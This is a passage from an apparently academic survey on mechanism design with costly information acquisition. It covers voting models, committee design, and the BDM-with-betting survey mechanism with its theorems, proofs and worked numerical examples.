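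Even when the risk is present, the better policy wins in another equilibrium. In the three-voter example, the uninformed voters could all support the reform, and it would always pass. Camara and colleagues cite the example to show that standard voting procedures can miss the ex-ante benchmark even in favorable equilibria, but it shows only that majority rule doesn't guarantee this benchmark in every equilibrium. By contrast, the zoom-lens company's estimate under the BDM mechanism was wrong however participants coordinated.

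### How a large electorate can still decide well

A majority can be right even if each of its members knows very little. Martinelli's working paper *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003; journal version 2006) examines when this holds if information is costly to voters. In the model, one of two options is better for all moderate voters, who initially consider each equally likely to be the better one. A few partisans always vote the same way. A moderate voter who acquires information of quality *x* identifies the better option with probability ½ + *x*, at a cost *C*(*x*).

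Leaving the partisans aside, suppose that *N* voters each choose correctly with probability ½ + *x*. On average, the number of correct votes exceeds half by *Nx*, while chance moves it by about √*N*/2 either way. The majority's reliability depends on the ratio of the two, 2*x*√*N*. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the ratio is 2 and the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. A million voters who are each right 50.1 percent of the time do equally well. The majority therefore becomes more reliable as the electorate grows, provided that *x* shrinks more slowly than 1/√*N*.

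The reward for learning also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, because the chance of being pivotal does so in an even race. The outcome therefore depends on the cost of very small amounts of information. Martinelli considers the cost function *C*(*x*) = *x*^γ. If γ is above 2, very small amounts of information cost almost nothing, and the chance of a correct decision approaches certainty as the electorate grows. If γ is below 2, the chance approaches 50 percent. If γ is exactly 2, it approaches a value in between, which is about 74 percent when the right decision is worth 1 and there are hardly any partisans. In general, the chance approaches certainty only if the marginal cost of information and the rate at which that cost rises are both zero at *x* = 0.

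If even the first bit of information has a price, voters in a large electorate buy none. Suppose the right decision is worth $200 more to a voter than the wrong one, and raising her accuracy from 50 to 51 percent costs 10 cents. With more than about 250 other voters, the chance that her vote decides the outcome is below 5 percent, so the extra accuracy is worth less than 10 cents to her and no voter learns anything.

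Martinelli defends his condition by pointing out that people come across political information all the time, so they need only pay a little attention. This is much more plausible for a presidential candidate than for a waterworks measure, where voters may have to read to page 30 of a budget to find the first useful fact. His result also implies that large elections are almost always very close, because voters would stop learning if they weren't.

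Martinelli's main model has a unique equilibrium when learning a little takes little enough effort, because voters begin exactly undecided. In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese lets voters lean toward one option and finds a second equilibrium, in which that option wins whether or not it is better. If most people vote for it without much study, the race isn't close, so each voter has little reason to study. If many people studied, a bad proposal would face a close race, and each voter would have more reason to study. Both patterns are stable, even when learning a little takes almost no effort. Martinelli's argument therefore shows that a large electorate can decide well, but whether it does depends on what voters expect of one another.

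Opinion polls can make learning more efficient, since they let voters save their attention for close races. Gomberg and Hoshino (2025), in *Elections with Opinion Polls*, model voters who can study both the issue and a poll. If voters acquire any information, the majority's chance of being right doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, because the gain from having more voters exactly offsets the loss from each learning less. If the electorate is large and starts out almost undecided, the majority is right more often with a poll than without one.

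The effort of learning also affects whose interests prevail when voters disagree. Heese (2022), in *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests*, studies a majority and a minority that want opposite policies but are unsure which policy is which. In one equilibrium, the group that learns more in total gets its way. In an example with 31 voters, the majority's policy wins 79 percent of the time if the minority has nothing at stake, but only 21 percent if each minority voter has four times as much at stake as each majority voter. If small amounts of information take less effort to acquire, these figures are 94 and 75 percent. Some of this influence may raise total welfare, since majority rule otherwise ignores how much people care. However, groups that find learning easier also gain an advantage, whatever their stakes.

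### Committees that use no money

A planner who cannot make a city of 10,000 study the measure could delegate the decision to a small committee and design its rules so that the members study it. Suppose the right decision is worth $1,000 more to each member than the wrong one, and both options seem equally good at first. A member who studies the measure identifies the better option 90% of the time, while one who guesses is right half the time. Under majority rule, if all the other members study, a member's expected benefit from studying is the probability that the others split evenly, times 0.4 (the gain in accuracy), times $1,000.

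| Committee size | Reward to each member for studying | Chance of the right decision if all study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 90% |
| 3 | $72 | 97.2% |
| 5 | $19.44 | 99.1% |
| 7 | $5.83 | 99.7% |

If studying takes $25 worth of a member's time, the planner can get a committee of three to study but not a committee of five. A smaller committee gives each vote more influence but provides fewer opinions.

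In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) lets the planner choose both the committee's size and its voting rule. The rule determines when a member's vote decides the outcome. If change requires unanimity, her vote matters only when everyone else already supports change, and their evidence will then outweigh her own unless she began as a strong skeptic. Persico proves that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds whatever the members' preferences and learning costs, so a planner can apply it without knowing either. Unanimity is therefore unlikely to be best for a panel of citizens who can form only a rough opinion.

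A planner can also motivate a larger committee by making the outcome uncertain after a close vote. Suppose he appoints five members and announces that he will overrule a 3–2 majority one time in ten, but never a larger one. Each member's reward for studying rises from $19.44 to $27.36, enough to cover the $25 cost. The gain comes mainly from cases in which the other four split 3–1 for the better option, which happens 29 percent of the time. Under majority rule, a member's vote would not matter in these cases, but now a correct vote makes it 4–1 and ensures that the planner won't overrule the majority. The committee decides correctly 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent for the committee of three.

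*Information Acquisition in Committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) shows that such waste is often part of the best design. When learning takes little enough effort and there are too many candidates for a rule that makes full use of their reports to motivate them all, the best mechanism ignores some of what members report. The paper also shows that adding candidates beyond some number doesn't help. The planner must commit in advance to a decision he will regret. In the example, a 3–2 majority is right nine times in ten, yet he has to overrule it one time in ten. If members suspect that he will go back on this, they have no reason to study.

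The planner can also ask members one at a time. With a committee of three, he can stop after two if they agree, so he needs the third only 18 percent of the time. The decision is as accurate as before, but on average 2.18 members study instead of three. If members knew their place in the sequence, the first two would each have a reward of $72 for studying, and the third, whose report would decide the outcome, would have a reward of $400. If they don't know their place, anyone asked might be the third, and the average reward is $99. If studying cost $80, three members voting simultaneously would not all study, but members asked one at a time without knowing their place would.

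Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, prove that a sequential scheme of this kind is the best of all mechanisms when members have identical preferences. The planner picks members at random and tells them neither their position nor what others reported. Among schemes that always follow the evidence, the best one stops once the evidence is strong enough, and the required strength falls with each report. But when learning takes very little effort, the best scheme again sometimes goes against the evidence. The secrecy may be hard to maintain, because members who talk to one another may work out where they stand in the sequence. It also rules out the open deliberation that many people expect from a citizens' committee.

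A planner who knows people's biases can also use them. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that more polarized committees acquire more information under a given voting rule. The best committee in this model decides by unanimity. It has one decisive member with a moderate bias toward one option, and all the others are strongly biased the other way and are there to provide information. Such a committee does not represent the public, and the planner needs to know each member's leanings before making appointments.

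The designs of Gerardi and Yariv and of Gershkov and Szentes require members to want the same thing, which may be true of a jury but is doubtful for a ballot measure with winners and losers. In most of these designs, the planner also has to know how accurate and how costly the members' information is to choose the right size or stopping point. Camara and colleagues consider a planner who knows neither.

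### Why pricing votes does not solve the problem

Majority rule ignores how much people care about the outcome, and two well-known mechanisms correct this with money. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant reports her value, the option with the higher total wins, and anyone whose report changes the outcome pays the net loss that the change imposes on the others, as measured by their reports. Under quadratic voting, participants buy votes, and the total price each person pays rises with the square of the number she buys. Both mechanisms work well when participants know their values, but Camara and colleagues point out that neither accounts for the cost of learning them.

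Suppose 10,000 citizens have read the waterworks measure, each equally likely to value it at $200 or −$200, and one more citizen has yet to read it. Under VCG, her report changes the outcome only if the others' reports cancel out exactly, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. Reading is worth 80 cents to her, the same as under majority rule. Under quadratic voting, suppose the first vote costs $1 and each vote raises the measure's chance of passing by 0.8 percentage points. After reading the measure, she would buy 0.8 of a vote for 64 cents and gain an expected $1.28, so reading is worth a net 64 cents.

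Neither mechanism pays her for what her discovery would be worth to others. VCG charges participants according to the values that others report, which don't reflect her discovery if the others are uninformed. The mechanisms also don't guarantee that someone who is only partly informed will report honestly. When values depend on a shared state, the reports or votes that would make her own decisive are evidence about her value, so she faces the same problem as the board member with the failed test. Camara and colleagues instead propose majority-rule-with-betting, which pays voters for predicting the vote share, so their reward for learning doesn't depend on whether their vote is pivotal.

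## Theory: paying people to predict the average answer

Under the BDM mechanism, learning is never worth more to a participant than an eighth of the price range, and under majority rule it is worth little unless her vote is likely to decide the outcome. Payments for forecasts have no such limit. Camara and colleagues therefore add a forecast to the BDM mechanism and pay each participant for predicting the average value the others report. They call this BDM-with-betting.

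### How BDM-with-betting works

The meal-kit company could run its survey as follows.

1. It recruits participants and announces the rules, including a scale λ for the forecast payments. It also offers trial kits to anyone who wants them.
2. Participants have a few weeks to learn whatever they like. The company does not check whether they cook with the kits, read about them or do nothing.
3. Each participant forecasts the average value that the other participants will report. She gives a probability for each possible average, such as an even chance of $30 and $70.
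4. Each participant reports her own value for a month's subscription. The company draws a price between $0 and $100, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her report.
5. The company works out the average of the other participants' reports, scores her forecast against it, and pays her λ times the score.
6. The company takes the average of all the reported values as its estimate. It makes no use of the forecasts.

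The company can score the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. Suppose the other participants' reports average $70. Someone who was certain of $70 receives no penalty. Someone who gave even chances to $30 and $70 put a probability of one-half on the average being below each amount in between, when it was above all of them. Her squared error is 0.25 at each amount, which adds up to a penalty of $10 over the $40 span. Someone who was certain of $30 receives a penalty of $40.

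No penalty can exceed $100, so the company can set the score at $100 minus the penalty and never has to collect money from forecasters who do badly. With λ = 5, the three forecasters receive $500, $450 and $300.

A participant's own report does not enter the average she is forecasting, so it cannot affect her forecast payment. She therefore does best to report honestly, for the same reason as in the BDM mechanism alone. Camara and colleagues note that other methods of eliciting honest values would also work, such as a price list on which she marks the prices she would accept before the planner draws one of them.

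Economists had already proposed paying people according to one another's answers, for example in the peer-prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005). Those payments have to give people a reason to answer truthfully, because the planner has nothing to sell and cannot check the answers. As far as Camara and colleagues know, all peer-prediction mechanisms also have equilibria in which people do not tell the truth. In BDM-with-betting, the sale of the product gives people a reason to answer truthfully, so the forecast payment only has to get them to learn about the product.

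### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Camara and colleagues prove their main result about surveys, Theorem 1, for a planner whose loss is the squared error in predicting the value of a consumer he has not interviewed. There is a sequence of mechanisms, one for each sample size, that

1. guarantees the ex-ante benchmark in all equilibria, and
2. guarantees the ex-post benchmark in favorable equilibria.

The mechanisms in the sequence are BDM-with-betting with a scale λ that grows without limit as the sample grows. The sequence guarantees a benchmark if the planner's expected loss is no higher than the benchmark in the limit of very large samples, for every pattern of values, signals and learning costs that the model allows. The first guarantee holds in every equilibrium. The second requires that, for each such pattern, there is at least one equilibrium at every large enough sample size that brings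 the planner's loss down to the ex-post benchmark.

In the meal-kit example, with a large enough sample and scale, the company can thus count on a loss of about 500 at worst and can hope for a loss of 100. The BDM mechanism on its own doesn't guarantee even the first figure, as the zoom-lens example showed.

The planner chooses λ knowing only the range of the participants' possible values. Camara and colleagues point out that a fixed λ would be enough if he also knew how those values varied and how much effort learning took. Without that knowledge, any fixed λ would be too small for some population in which learning takes more effort, and only a λ that keeps growing will eventually be large enough for every population.

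### Why it is enough to learn about other people

The forecast payment rewards a participant for learning about other people's answers, but the company wants her to learn what the kits are worth to her. Camara and colleagues call the mechanism naive for this reason. It still works because the company needs only the average value. Independent errors cancel in a large sample, so participants have to remove only the errors they share.

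A participant often has a reason to remove a shared error herself. Suppose the average report tends to be high when people like her are overestimating their values. If she knew she was overestimating hers, she would forecast a higher average and earn more. She can find out by learning her true value and comparing it with what she would otherwise have reported. When λ is large enough, she does this and stops learning only when her remaining error is unrelated to the average report.

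This argument can fail when nobody has learned anything, because the average report may then be the same whatever the state, and knowing one's own error does not help to forecast that average. All participants can be wrong together, with no reason for any of them to find out. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees the ex-post benchmark only in favorable equilibria.

### The meal kits with and without a shared state

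Camara and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with values of the form

*v* = β ω + ε,

where ω is the state, which is the same for everyone, ε is a matter of individual taste, and β determines how much the state matters. The meal kits fit this formula if *v* is the amount by which a shopper's value lies above or below $50. Let ω be +$20 if the ingredients arrive fresh and −$20 if they arrive stale, with even chances, and let ε be +$10 or −$10, independently for each shopper. A participant can learn her value by cooking with the trial kits, which takes $50 worth of her time. Under the BDM mechanism alone, with prices from $0 to $100, she would gain at most $2.50 by doing so.

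When β = 0, freshness doesn't matter to anyone, so half the population values the kits at $60 and half at $40 in every state. If nobody learns, everyone reports $50, and if everyone learns, the average is still $50. Everyone can forecast the average perfectly without cooking anything, so λ gives nobody a reason to learn. This doesn't hurt the company, because its loss is 100 either way, which is both the ex-ante and the ex-post benchmark.

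When β = 1, the values are those of the original example, $60 or $80 if the food is fresh and $20 or $40 if it is stale. Suppose a participant expects all the others to cook with the kits and report what they find. Their average will be $70 if the food is fresh and $30 if it is stale. If she doesn't cook, her best forecast gives the two averages even chances, at a penalty of $10. If she cooks, she learns from her own value whether the food is fresh, so she knows the average and avoids the penalty. Cooking is thus worth 10λ dollars in forecast payments, plus the $2.50 from the BDM mechanism. With λ = 5 it is worth $52.50 and costs her $50, so she cooks. The same holds for everyone else, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to learn. The company's estimate is then the correct $70 or $30, and its loss is 100.

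Now suppose she expects the others to learn nothing and report $50. She can forecast $50 with certainty, and learning about the kits wouldn't improve her forecast. Cooking is worth only $2.50 to her, so she doesn't cook. There is therefore also an equilibrium in which nobody learns, however large λ is. The company estimates $50 and is wrong by $20 in every state. Its loss is 500, the same as the ex-ante benchmark.

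A third equilibrium lies between these. If λ is 50 and each participant expects 9.5 percent of the others to cook, the average report differs between the states by just enough to make cooking worth exactly $50 to her, so she is willing to cook with the same probability. The company's loss is then about 428.

The estimate can be right even if participants don't learn their own tastes. Suppose a laboratory sold a freshness test for $5. With λ = 5 and the other participants informed, a participant would buy the test instead of spending $50 worth of time on cooking, because the test is just as useful as cooking for the forecast. She would then report $70 or $30, her best guess given the state, and be wrong by $10 because she doesn't know her own taste. These errors are independent across participants, and the average is correct. But the company would learn nothing about how values vary around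 the average, so the method fails for questions such as how many people would pay $75.

### Initial information can rule out ignorance

The uninformed equilibrium depends on the average report being the same in every state, which a little free information can change. Suppose each participant first gets one free dinner, which she dislikes only if the subscription is worth $20 to her. Participants who dislike it report $20. For the others, values of $80, $60 and $40 remain equally likely, so without further learning they report $60. Everyone therefore reports $60 if the food is usually fresh, but if it is usually stale, half report $60 and half report $20, for an average of $40.

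The average now moves with the state even if nobody cooks, so knowing the state raises a participant's expected forecast payment whatever the others do. A participant who liked her dinner puts the chance that the food is fresh at two-thirds. If the others don't cook, their average will be $60 or $40, and her expected penalty before multiplying by λ is 2/3 × 1/3 × 20, or about $4.44. Cooking removes this penalty, which is worth more than $50 to her when λ = 12. If the others do cook, the averages are further apart, and cooking is worth even more to her. In every equilibrium, everyone who doesn't already know her value learns it, and the company's loss is 100.

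Camara and colleagues give a variant of this kind with smaller numbers. They print its reports as 2/3 and −2, but these should be 1 and −1. Their conclusion still holds, because the average differs between the states and learning one's own value reveals the state. They leave open the empirical question of how often real participants start with enough information to rule out the uninformed equilibrium, and they prove that no mechanism can rule out bad equilibria for every population.

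### When learning removes its own reward

The zoom-lens example shows a different complication. Under the BDM mechanism alone, the average report was $66.67 if the free compatibility checker was faulty and $33.33 if it worked, although the true average was always $50. Nobody paid the technician for a definite answer. Suppose he charges $120 for one.

Suppose the planner adds a forecast payment. A participant with a green light believes the checker is faulty with a probability of two-thirds, so her expected penalty is 2/3 × 1/3 × 33.33, or $7.41. If the technician finds that the lens doesn't fit, the checker must be faulty, and she can forecast the average exactly. If the lens fits, the checker is equally likely to be faulty or working. Averaged over both findings, her expected penalty falls to $5.56, so the technician's answer is worth $1.85 times λ from the forecast payment, plus $11.11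 from the BDM mechanism. This exceeds his fee when λ is above about 59.

But if every participant with a green light paid the technician, the average report would always be $50. Nobody would need information to forecast it, so nobody would pay him. In equilibrium, therefore, some of these participants pay and the rest don't, and the average varies just enough to make his answer worth $120. With λ = 588, about 90 percent pay, and the average report is off by $1.67 instead of $16.67. With λ ten times larger, 99 percent pay and the average is off by 17 cents.

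Participants must either choose at random or split into those who learn and those who don't. Camara and colleagues note that more complicated cases of this kind may have no equilibrium in which each participant makes a definite choice of what to learn. They therefore prove indirectly that suitable equilibria exist, without constructing them.

### The steps of the proof

Let *e* be a participant's error, the difference between her value and the value she reports. She reports her best guess given what she has learned, so *e* is zero on average across everything that might happen. In a large sample, individual quirks cancel, and what is left is the shared error, the average of *e* in a given state. Since the shared error equals the average value minus the average report, its variance across states is

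Var(shared error) = Cov(*e*, average value) − Cov(*e*, average report),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities move together. The estimate is right in every state if both covariances are zero. Camara and colleagues show that the covariance with the average report vanishes in every equilibrium, and that the covariance with the average value vanishes in at least one.

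**The profitable deviation.** Suppose that in some equilibrium a participant's error has covariance *C* with the average report. She could acquire the revealing signal on top of everything she already has. She would then know her value as well as what she would otherwise have reported, and hence her error, which would improve her forecast. Camara and colleagues show that her expected forecast payment would rise by at least

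λ *C*²/(*v*_H − *v*_L)³,

where *v*_L and *v*_H are the lowest and highest possible values. Let *c̄* be the most that it could cost her to acquire all the signals available to her. Extra knowledge cannot lower what she expects from the BDM mechanism, so she would deviate if the rise in her forecast payment exceeded *c̄*. Nobody deviates in an equilibrium, and therefore

|*C*| ≤ √((*v*_H − *v*_L)³ *c̄*/λ).

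As λ grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. This step uses the model's two main assumptions, that she can learn her value at a finite cost and that nothing she has already learned prevents her from doing so. The second assumption might fail for a participant who has one free weekend and spends it testing the kits' freshness, because she might not have time left to cook them.

**The ex-ante benchmark.** Once errors are unrelated to the average report, any movement in that average reflects a real difference in values. Camara and colleagues expand the squared loss and find that, in large samples, it approaches

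Var(*v*) − Var(average report).

In any equilibrium, the planner's loss is at most Var(*v*), the ex-ante benchmark. In the meal-kit example, Var(*v*) is 500. The average report has a variance of 400 when everyone learns and zero when nobody does, so the planner's loss is 100 in the first case and 500 in the second. Under the BDM mechanism alone, variation in the average can increase the planner's loss. In the zoom-lens example, the average had a variance of 278 and raised the loss by the same amount.

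The covariance between errors and the average value takes more work because it is not zero in every equilibrium. For example, when no one cooks with the meal kits, each participant's error is high exactly when the true average is high. Camara and colleagues deal with this by changing the learning costs. They rank signals by how well someone could use them to forecast the population's average value. They then define an "auxiliary instance," in which any signal that ranks below the combination of all available signals is infinitely expensive.

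In the auxiliary version of the meal-kit example, staying ignorant has infinite cost, while cooking and the laboratory test cost what they did before. A participant's error then cannot be related to the average value. If it were, she could forecast that average better by adding her revealing signal, but no signal can improve on the one she already has. This and the bound on *C* imply that the shared error disappears in every equilibrium of the auxiliary version as the sample and λ grow.

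**The return to the original.** It remains to show that participants would behave in the same way at their real learning costs. In an equilibrium of the auxiliary instance, the average report is close to the average value when the sample is large. A signal that is worse for forecasting the average value is therefore also worse for forecasting the average report. There are finitely many signals, so there is a smallest gap, δ, between the score that the best signals earn and the score that any inferior one earns. A participant who switched to an inferior signal would lose at least λδ/2 in forecast payments. She would save at most *c̄* in learning costs and gain at most *v*_H − *v*_L from the BDM mechanism. Once

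λδ/2 ≥ *c̄* + *v*_H − *v*_L,

she has no reason to switch, and the equilibrium of the auxiliary instance is also an equilibrium of the original. In the meal-kit example without the laboratory test, δ is $10, *c̄* is $50 and the range is $100, so λ = 30 is enough. The planner knows neither δ nor *c̄*, and for that reason he has to let λ grow.

### How large the scale must be

The bound on *C* contains the square root of λ, so making it ten times smaller takes a scale a hundred times larger. Because *C* is a covariance, it limits the square of the shared error. In the favorable equilibria that the proof identifies, the squared shared error is at most

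(*v*_H − *v*_L)²/*n* + √((*v*_H − *v*_L)³ *c̄*/λ),

where *n* is the sample size. A hundredfold larger λ therefore makes the second term ten times smaller but reduces the error in dollars only by a factor of about three. For a tenfold reduction in dollars, λ has to grow ten-thousandfold. With values between $0 and $100, learning costs of at most $50 and a very large sample, the bound works out as follows.

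| Scale λ | Largest squared shared error | Largest shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71 | $8.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | $2.66 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.71 | $0.84 |

These scales are far too large for a real survey. At λ = 10,000, the planner would promise each participant up to $1 million. They are so large because the bound has to cover every population that the model allows, including very awkward ones. Much smaller stakes are enough in both worked examples. If all the others cook with the meal kits, a participant who doesn't has an error whose covariance with the average report is 400. The general formula guarantees only that cooking is worth at least 16 cents times λ, but it is actually worth $10 times λ. A planner who relied on the formula would choose a scale above 312 when 5 is enough. In the zoom-lens example, the error in dollars shrinks in inverse proportion to λ, rather than to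 its fourth root.

Even at the smaller stakes of λ = 5, the meal-kit company would pay each participant $500, or half a million dollars for 1,000 participants, to make a $50 difference between an informed forecast and an uninformed one. At λ = 588, the lens company would pay each participant more than $58,000 to learn about a product worth at most $100. Nearly all of this money is a fixed amount that keeps participants from owing money after a bad forecast but doesn't affect their motive to learn. A planner could pay much less by restricting forecasts to a narrower range, if they knew roughly where the average would fall, or by collecting fines, although few people would join a survey that might fine them thousands of dollars.

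### What the theorem leaves open

Under Theorem 1, some sample size and payment scale are large enough for each population taken separately. But the theorem sets no limit on either, so the planner cannot tell from it whether his own survey has reached them. With 1,000 participants, the first term of the bound alone allows a shared error of about $3 when values range over $100.

The theorem also requires participants to start with the same beliefs about the state. Suppose three-quarters of the meal-kit participants are convinced that the food is fresh, the rest are convinced that it is stale, and everyone knows these proportions. Those who are sure it is fresh report $70 and the others report $30, for an average of $60. All of them can forecast $60 without cooking, and none expects to learn anything about freshness from the kits. If the food is in fact stale, the estimate is $30 too high,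 and raising λ does not reduce the error. If the food is in fact equally likely to be fresh or stale, the company's average loss is 600, more than the 500 it would have from guessing $50.

Participants in the model also care only about their average earnings. A person who dislikes risk may prefer a cautious forecast that pays reasonably well in every state to an honest one, and the larger λ is, the more money is at stake. The estimate does not use the forecasts, so cautious forecasts do not harm it directly, but they matter if participants hedge instead of learning.

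Nobody appears to have published a test of BDM-with-betting on real people. In spring 2026 Camara's website listed the study as a working paper, presented at EC 2025, a conference on economics and computation. Laboratory work on scoring rules gives some reason for caution about the forecasting stage. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) studied the binarized scoring rule, which is designed to work even for people who dislike risk. More than 40 percent of participants' reports were wrong, even though they knew the true probabilities and had clear information about how the rule would pay them. BDM-with-betting is harder for participants, because before they start learning they have to work out how much a better forecast would earn them, and that depends on how much they expect strangers to learn.

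## Theory: what no mechanism can reliably recover

BDM-with-betting can recover the average value in a favorable equilibrium, but a company planning a launch usually also wants to know how many people would buy at a given price and which price would earn the most. Both answers depend on how widely values are spread around the average. Camara and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no mechanism can reliably reveal that spread, however many people the planner recruits and however much he pays them.

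### Two markets with the same average

Suppose a company plans to sell an air purifier and does not know which of two markets it faces. In the split market, the purifier relieves the allergies of half the population, who value it at $100, and does nothing for the other half, who value it at $0. In the uniform market, it makes every home slightly less dusty, and everyone values it at $50. Participants know which market they are in. But in the split market, a participant can learn whether the purifier helps her only by running it for months and keeping a symptom diary, which would take more than $200 worth of her time.

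| | Split market | Uniform market |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | $50 | $50 |
| Share who would buy at $60 once informed | 50% | none |
| Price that earns the most from informed buyers | $100 | $50 |
| What participants report under the BDM mechanism | $50 | $50 |

Everyone reports $50 in both markets. In the split market this is because nobody learns, so each person reports her average guess, and in the uniform market it is because the purifier is worth $50 to each person.

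If the company only wants to predict the value of a customer it has not interviewed, and its loss is the squared error, its best estimate is $50 in both markets, so confusing the two does no harm. Camara and colleagues call a loss function "not square-like" when this kind of confusion does matter. There must be two values such that the best estimate for a population split evenly between them differs from the best estimate for a population in which everyone has the value halfway between. The best estimate then depends on how spread out values are, and not only on their average.

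By Theorem 2, if the loss function is not square-like, no mechanism can guarantee even the ex-ante benchmark in every equilibrium and for every population. In the purifier example, that benchmark is a loss of zero, because neither market has a hidden state and a planner who knew the participants' initial beliefs would know the demand at every price exactly.

Some decisions require knowing only the average value. A charity that will give purifiers either to every household or to none can compare the average value with the cost of a purifier, since which households benefit does not affect the total.

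### Why the data look the same

The proof starts with an arbitrary mechanism and any equilibrium it has in the split market. It then shows that the uniform market has an equilibrium in which the planner receives the same data.

**Nobody learns in the split market.** A participant's value is independent of everyone else's, so learning it gives her no information about the messages the others will send and can only help her choose her own. Suppose she learns her value, sends message H if it is $100, and sends message L if it is $0. Let Δ be how much more likely she is to receive the purifier if she sends H instead of L, and let *D* be how much more money she receives, on average, if she sends L instead of H. She could avoid the effort of learning in two ways.

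- If she always sends H, she gives up *D* whenever the purifier is worthless to her, which costs her *D*/2 on average.
- If she always sends L, she gives up 100Δ − *D* whenever it is worth $100 to her, which costs her (100Δ − *D*)/2 on average.

The two losses add up to 50Δ. Since Δ is at most 1, the smaller loss is at most $25, and she will not learn if it costs more than that. Camara and colleagues use a cruder bound, so they set the learning cost above twice the gap between the two values ($200 here).

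**The same messages can form an equilibrium in both markets.** A message that brings the purifier with probability *X* and an average payment of *T* is worth 50*X* + *T* both to an uninformed participant in the split market and to a participant in the uniform market, who knows that her value is $50. If everyone in the uniform market sends the messages that people send in the split market, nobody gains by changing hers, so this is an equilibrium too.

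The planner's data then have the same distribution in both markets, and so does any estimate he computes from them. If he estimates that 25 percent would buy at $60, he is wrong by 25 percentage points in both markets, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. He faces the same problem when setting a price. A price of $50 earns $25 per person in the split market, half of what is possible, and a price of $100 earns nothing in the uniform market. His best hedge is to charge $100 with probability one third and $50 otherwise, which on average loses a third of the possible revenue in either market.

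However large the payment *T* is, it gives a participant no motive to learn, because it depends on her message and she can send any message without learning. Forecast payments give her no motive either, just as they gave none when the freshness of the meal kits affected nobody. Whether she expects the others to learn or to stay ignorant, she already knows what share of them will report each value.

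### Asking people which market they are in

Since the participants know the distribution of values, the planner could ask them for it. They would otherwise have no reason to be careful or honest, so he could threaten to fine everyone heavily unless all the answers agree. Everyone telling the truth is then an equilibrium.

Everyone in the uniform market answering "split" is also an equilibrium. A participant who expects that answer from the others would only be fined for contradicting them. The company would then set a price of $100 and sell nothing. Camara and colleagues reject such mechanisms because agreement on a false answer is as stable as agreement on the true one, so the mechanisms don't guarantee the ex-ante benchmark.

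A planner willing to ignore unfavorable equilibria might learn more this way. In a May 2025 version of the paper, Camara and colleagues consider this weaker standard but do not adopt it. They see no convincing reason to expect participants to settle on the truthful equilibrium, and they expect any new positive results to rely on especially unrealistic mechanisms. Even truthful answers would describe only what participants believe at the start. If the purifier's performance depended on a hidden defect, participants could tell the planner how likely they thought the defect was, but not whether it was there.

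### What extra assumptions change

Both purifier markets are extreme. To see whether a planner could do better with more reasonable populations, Camara and colleagues consider three restrictions and conclude that none meaningfully changes Theorem 2.

**Some people are informed from the start.** Suppose one participant in ten already knows whether the purifier helps her. In the split market, 5 percent then report $100, 5 percent report $0 and 90 percent report $50. The same reports would come from a third market, in which everyone is informed and 90 percent value the purifier at $50. The planner therefore can't safely discard the $50 reports as uninformed and infer from the rest that values are split. At a price of $60, half the population would buy in the split market but only 5 percent in the third. He could tell the two markets apart if he knew what share of participants were informed,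 but in this model he does not.

Suppose values are slightly correlated because a hidden state, such as next year's pollen level, affects everyone's value a little. Camara and colleagues adapt the proof by letting everyone observe the state for free. Once participants know it, their remaining uncertainty is independent again, so their own values tell them nothing more about one another's. Correlation therefore helps the planner only if people cannot easily learn its cause another way.

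**Learning is cheaper.** Suppose each person can learn her value for $5. A population split between $0 and $100 would learn under a well-chosen price. A population split between $41 and $59 would not, because learning is worth at most a quarter of the gap, or $4.50. The company therefore cannot distinguish this population from one in which everyone values the purifier at $50. The difference still matters for predicting demand, since at a price of $55 half of the split population would buy and nobody in the other would. It matters less for setting a price. A company that charges $41 sells to everyone in both cases and earns at most $9 per person less than it would at the best price, so cheap learning makes the pricing mistake much smaller.

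Camara and colleagues think it more promising to combine restrictions like these with a weaker goal, such as coming close to the benchmarks instead of meeting them. In their May version, they also raise the possibility of settling for a range. If values lie between $0 and $100 and the average is known to be $50, the share of people who would pay $60 could be anything from zero to 83 percent. But if the average is $90, at least 75 percent would pay $60, since otherwise the average could not be so high. An average far above or below the price can therefore be enough to decide on a launch.

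If people's errors are independent, informed values vary at least as much as reported ones, because a participant who does not know her value reports an average of the possible values. A company that estimates its demand curve from uninformed reports will therefore probably understate how much people differ.

The theorem also assumes that the planner cannot see whether people learn, so it does not cover a supervised trial like the paid month with the meal kits, where the payment depends on something other than a message.

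### Why even the average is not guaranteed

The May version also shows that a planner cannot be sure of recovering any statistic that varies across populations, including the average, if he wants the right answer in every equilibrium and not only in a favorable one. This holds even if some participants always learn their values for free.

Free information rules out the uninformed equilibrium only if it changes the reports, as it did in the meal-kit example with the free dinner. Suppose instead that a tenth of the participants are caterers who know that the kits are worth $50 to them whether or not the ingredients are fresh. For everyone else, the kits are worth $70 or $30, depending on freshness. If the others don't cook, they report $50 as well. Because the caterers' reports don't depend on freshness either, the average is $50 in both states, and nobody can improve her forecast by cooking.

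*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024) finds the same obstacle in a different problem. A chief executive must decide whether to sign a contract and hires two experts to tell her whether it is legally sound. Reviewing the contract takes them time, and she cannot check their reports afterwards. If the experts care only about money, every mechanism with finitely many messages has an equilibrium in which neither reads the contract, whatever bonuses it offers. When one expert's report does not depend on the contract, the other gains nothing by reading it. The argument extends to many mechanisms with infinitely many messages, but not to those that may have no equilibrium, such as a contest that rewards whoever names the larger whole number.

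### When reliable answers are possible

Pei and Strulovici have a positive result for a chief executive who accepts a favorable equilibrium. In the obvious scheme, the executive pays both experts a bonus and follows their reports if they agree, and tosses a coin if they don't. This works when everyone knows that the experts want only money, but a tiny chance that an expert is biased can make it fail.

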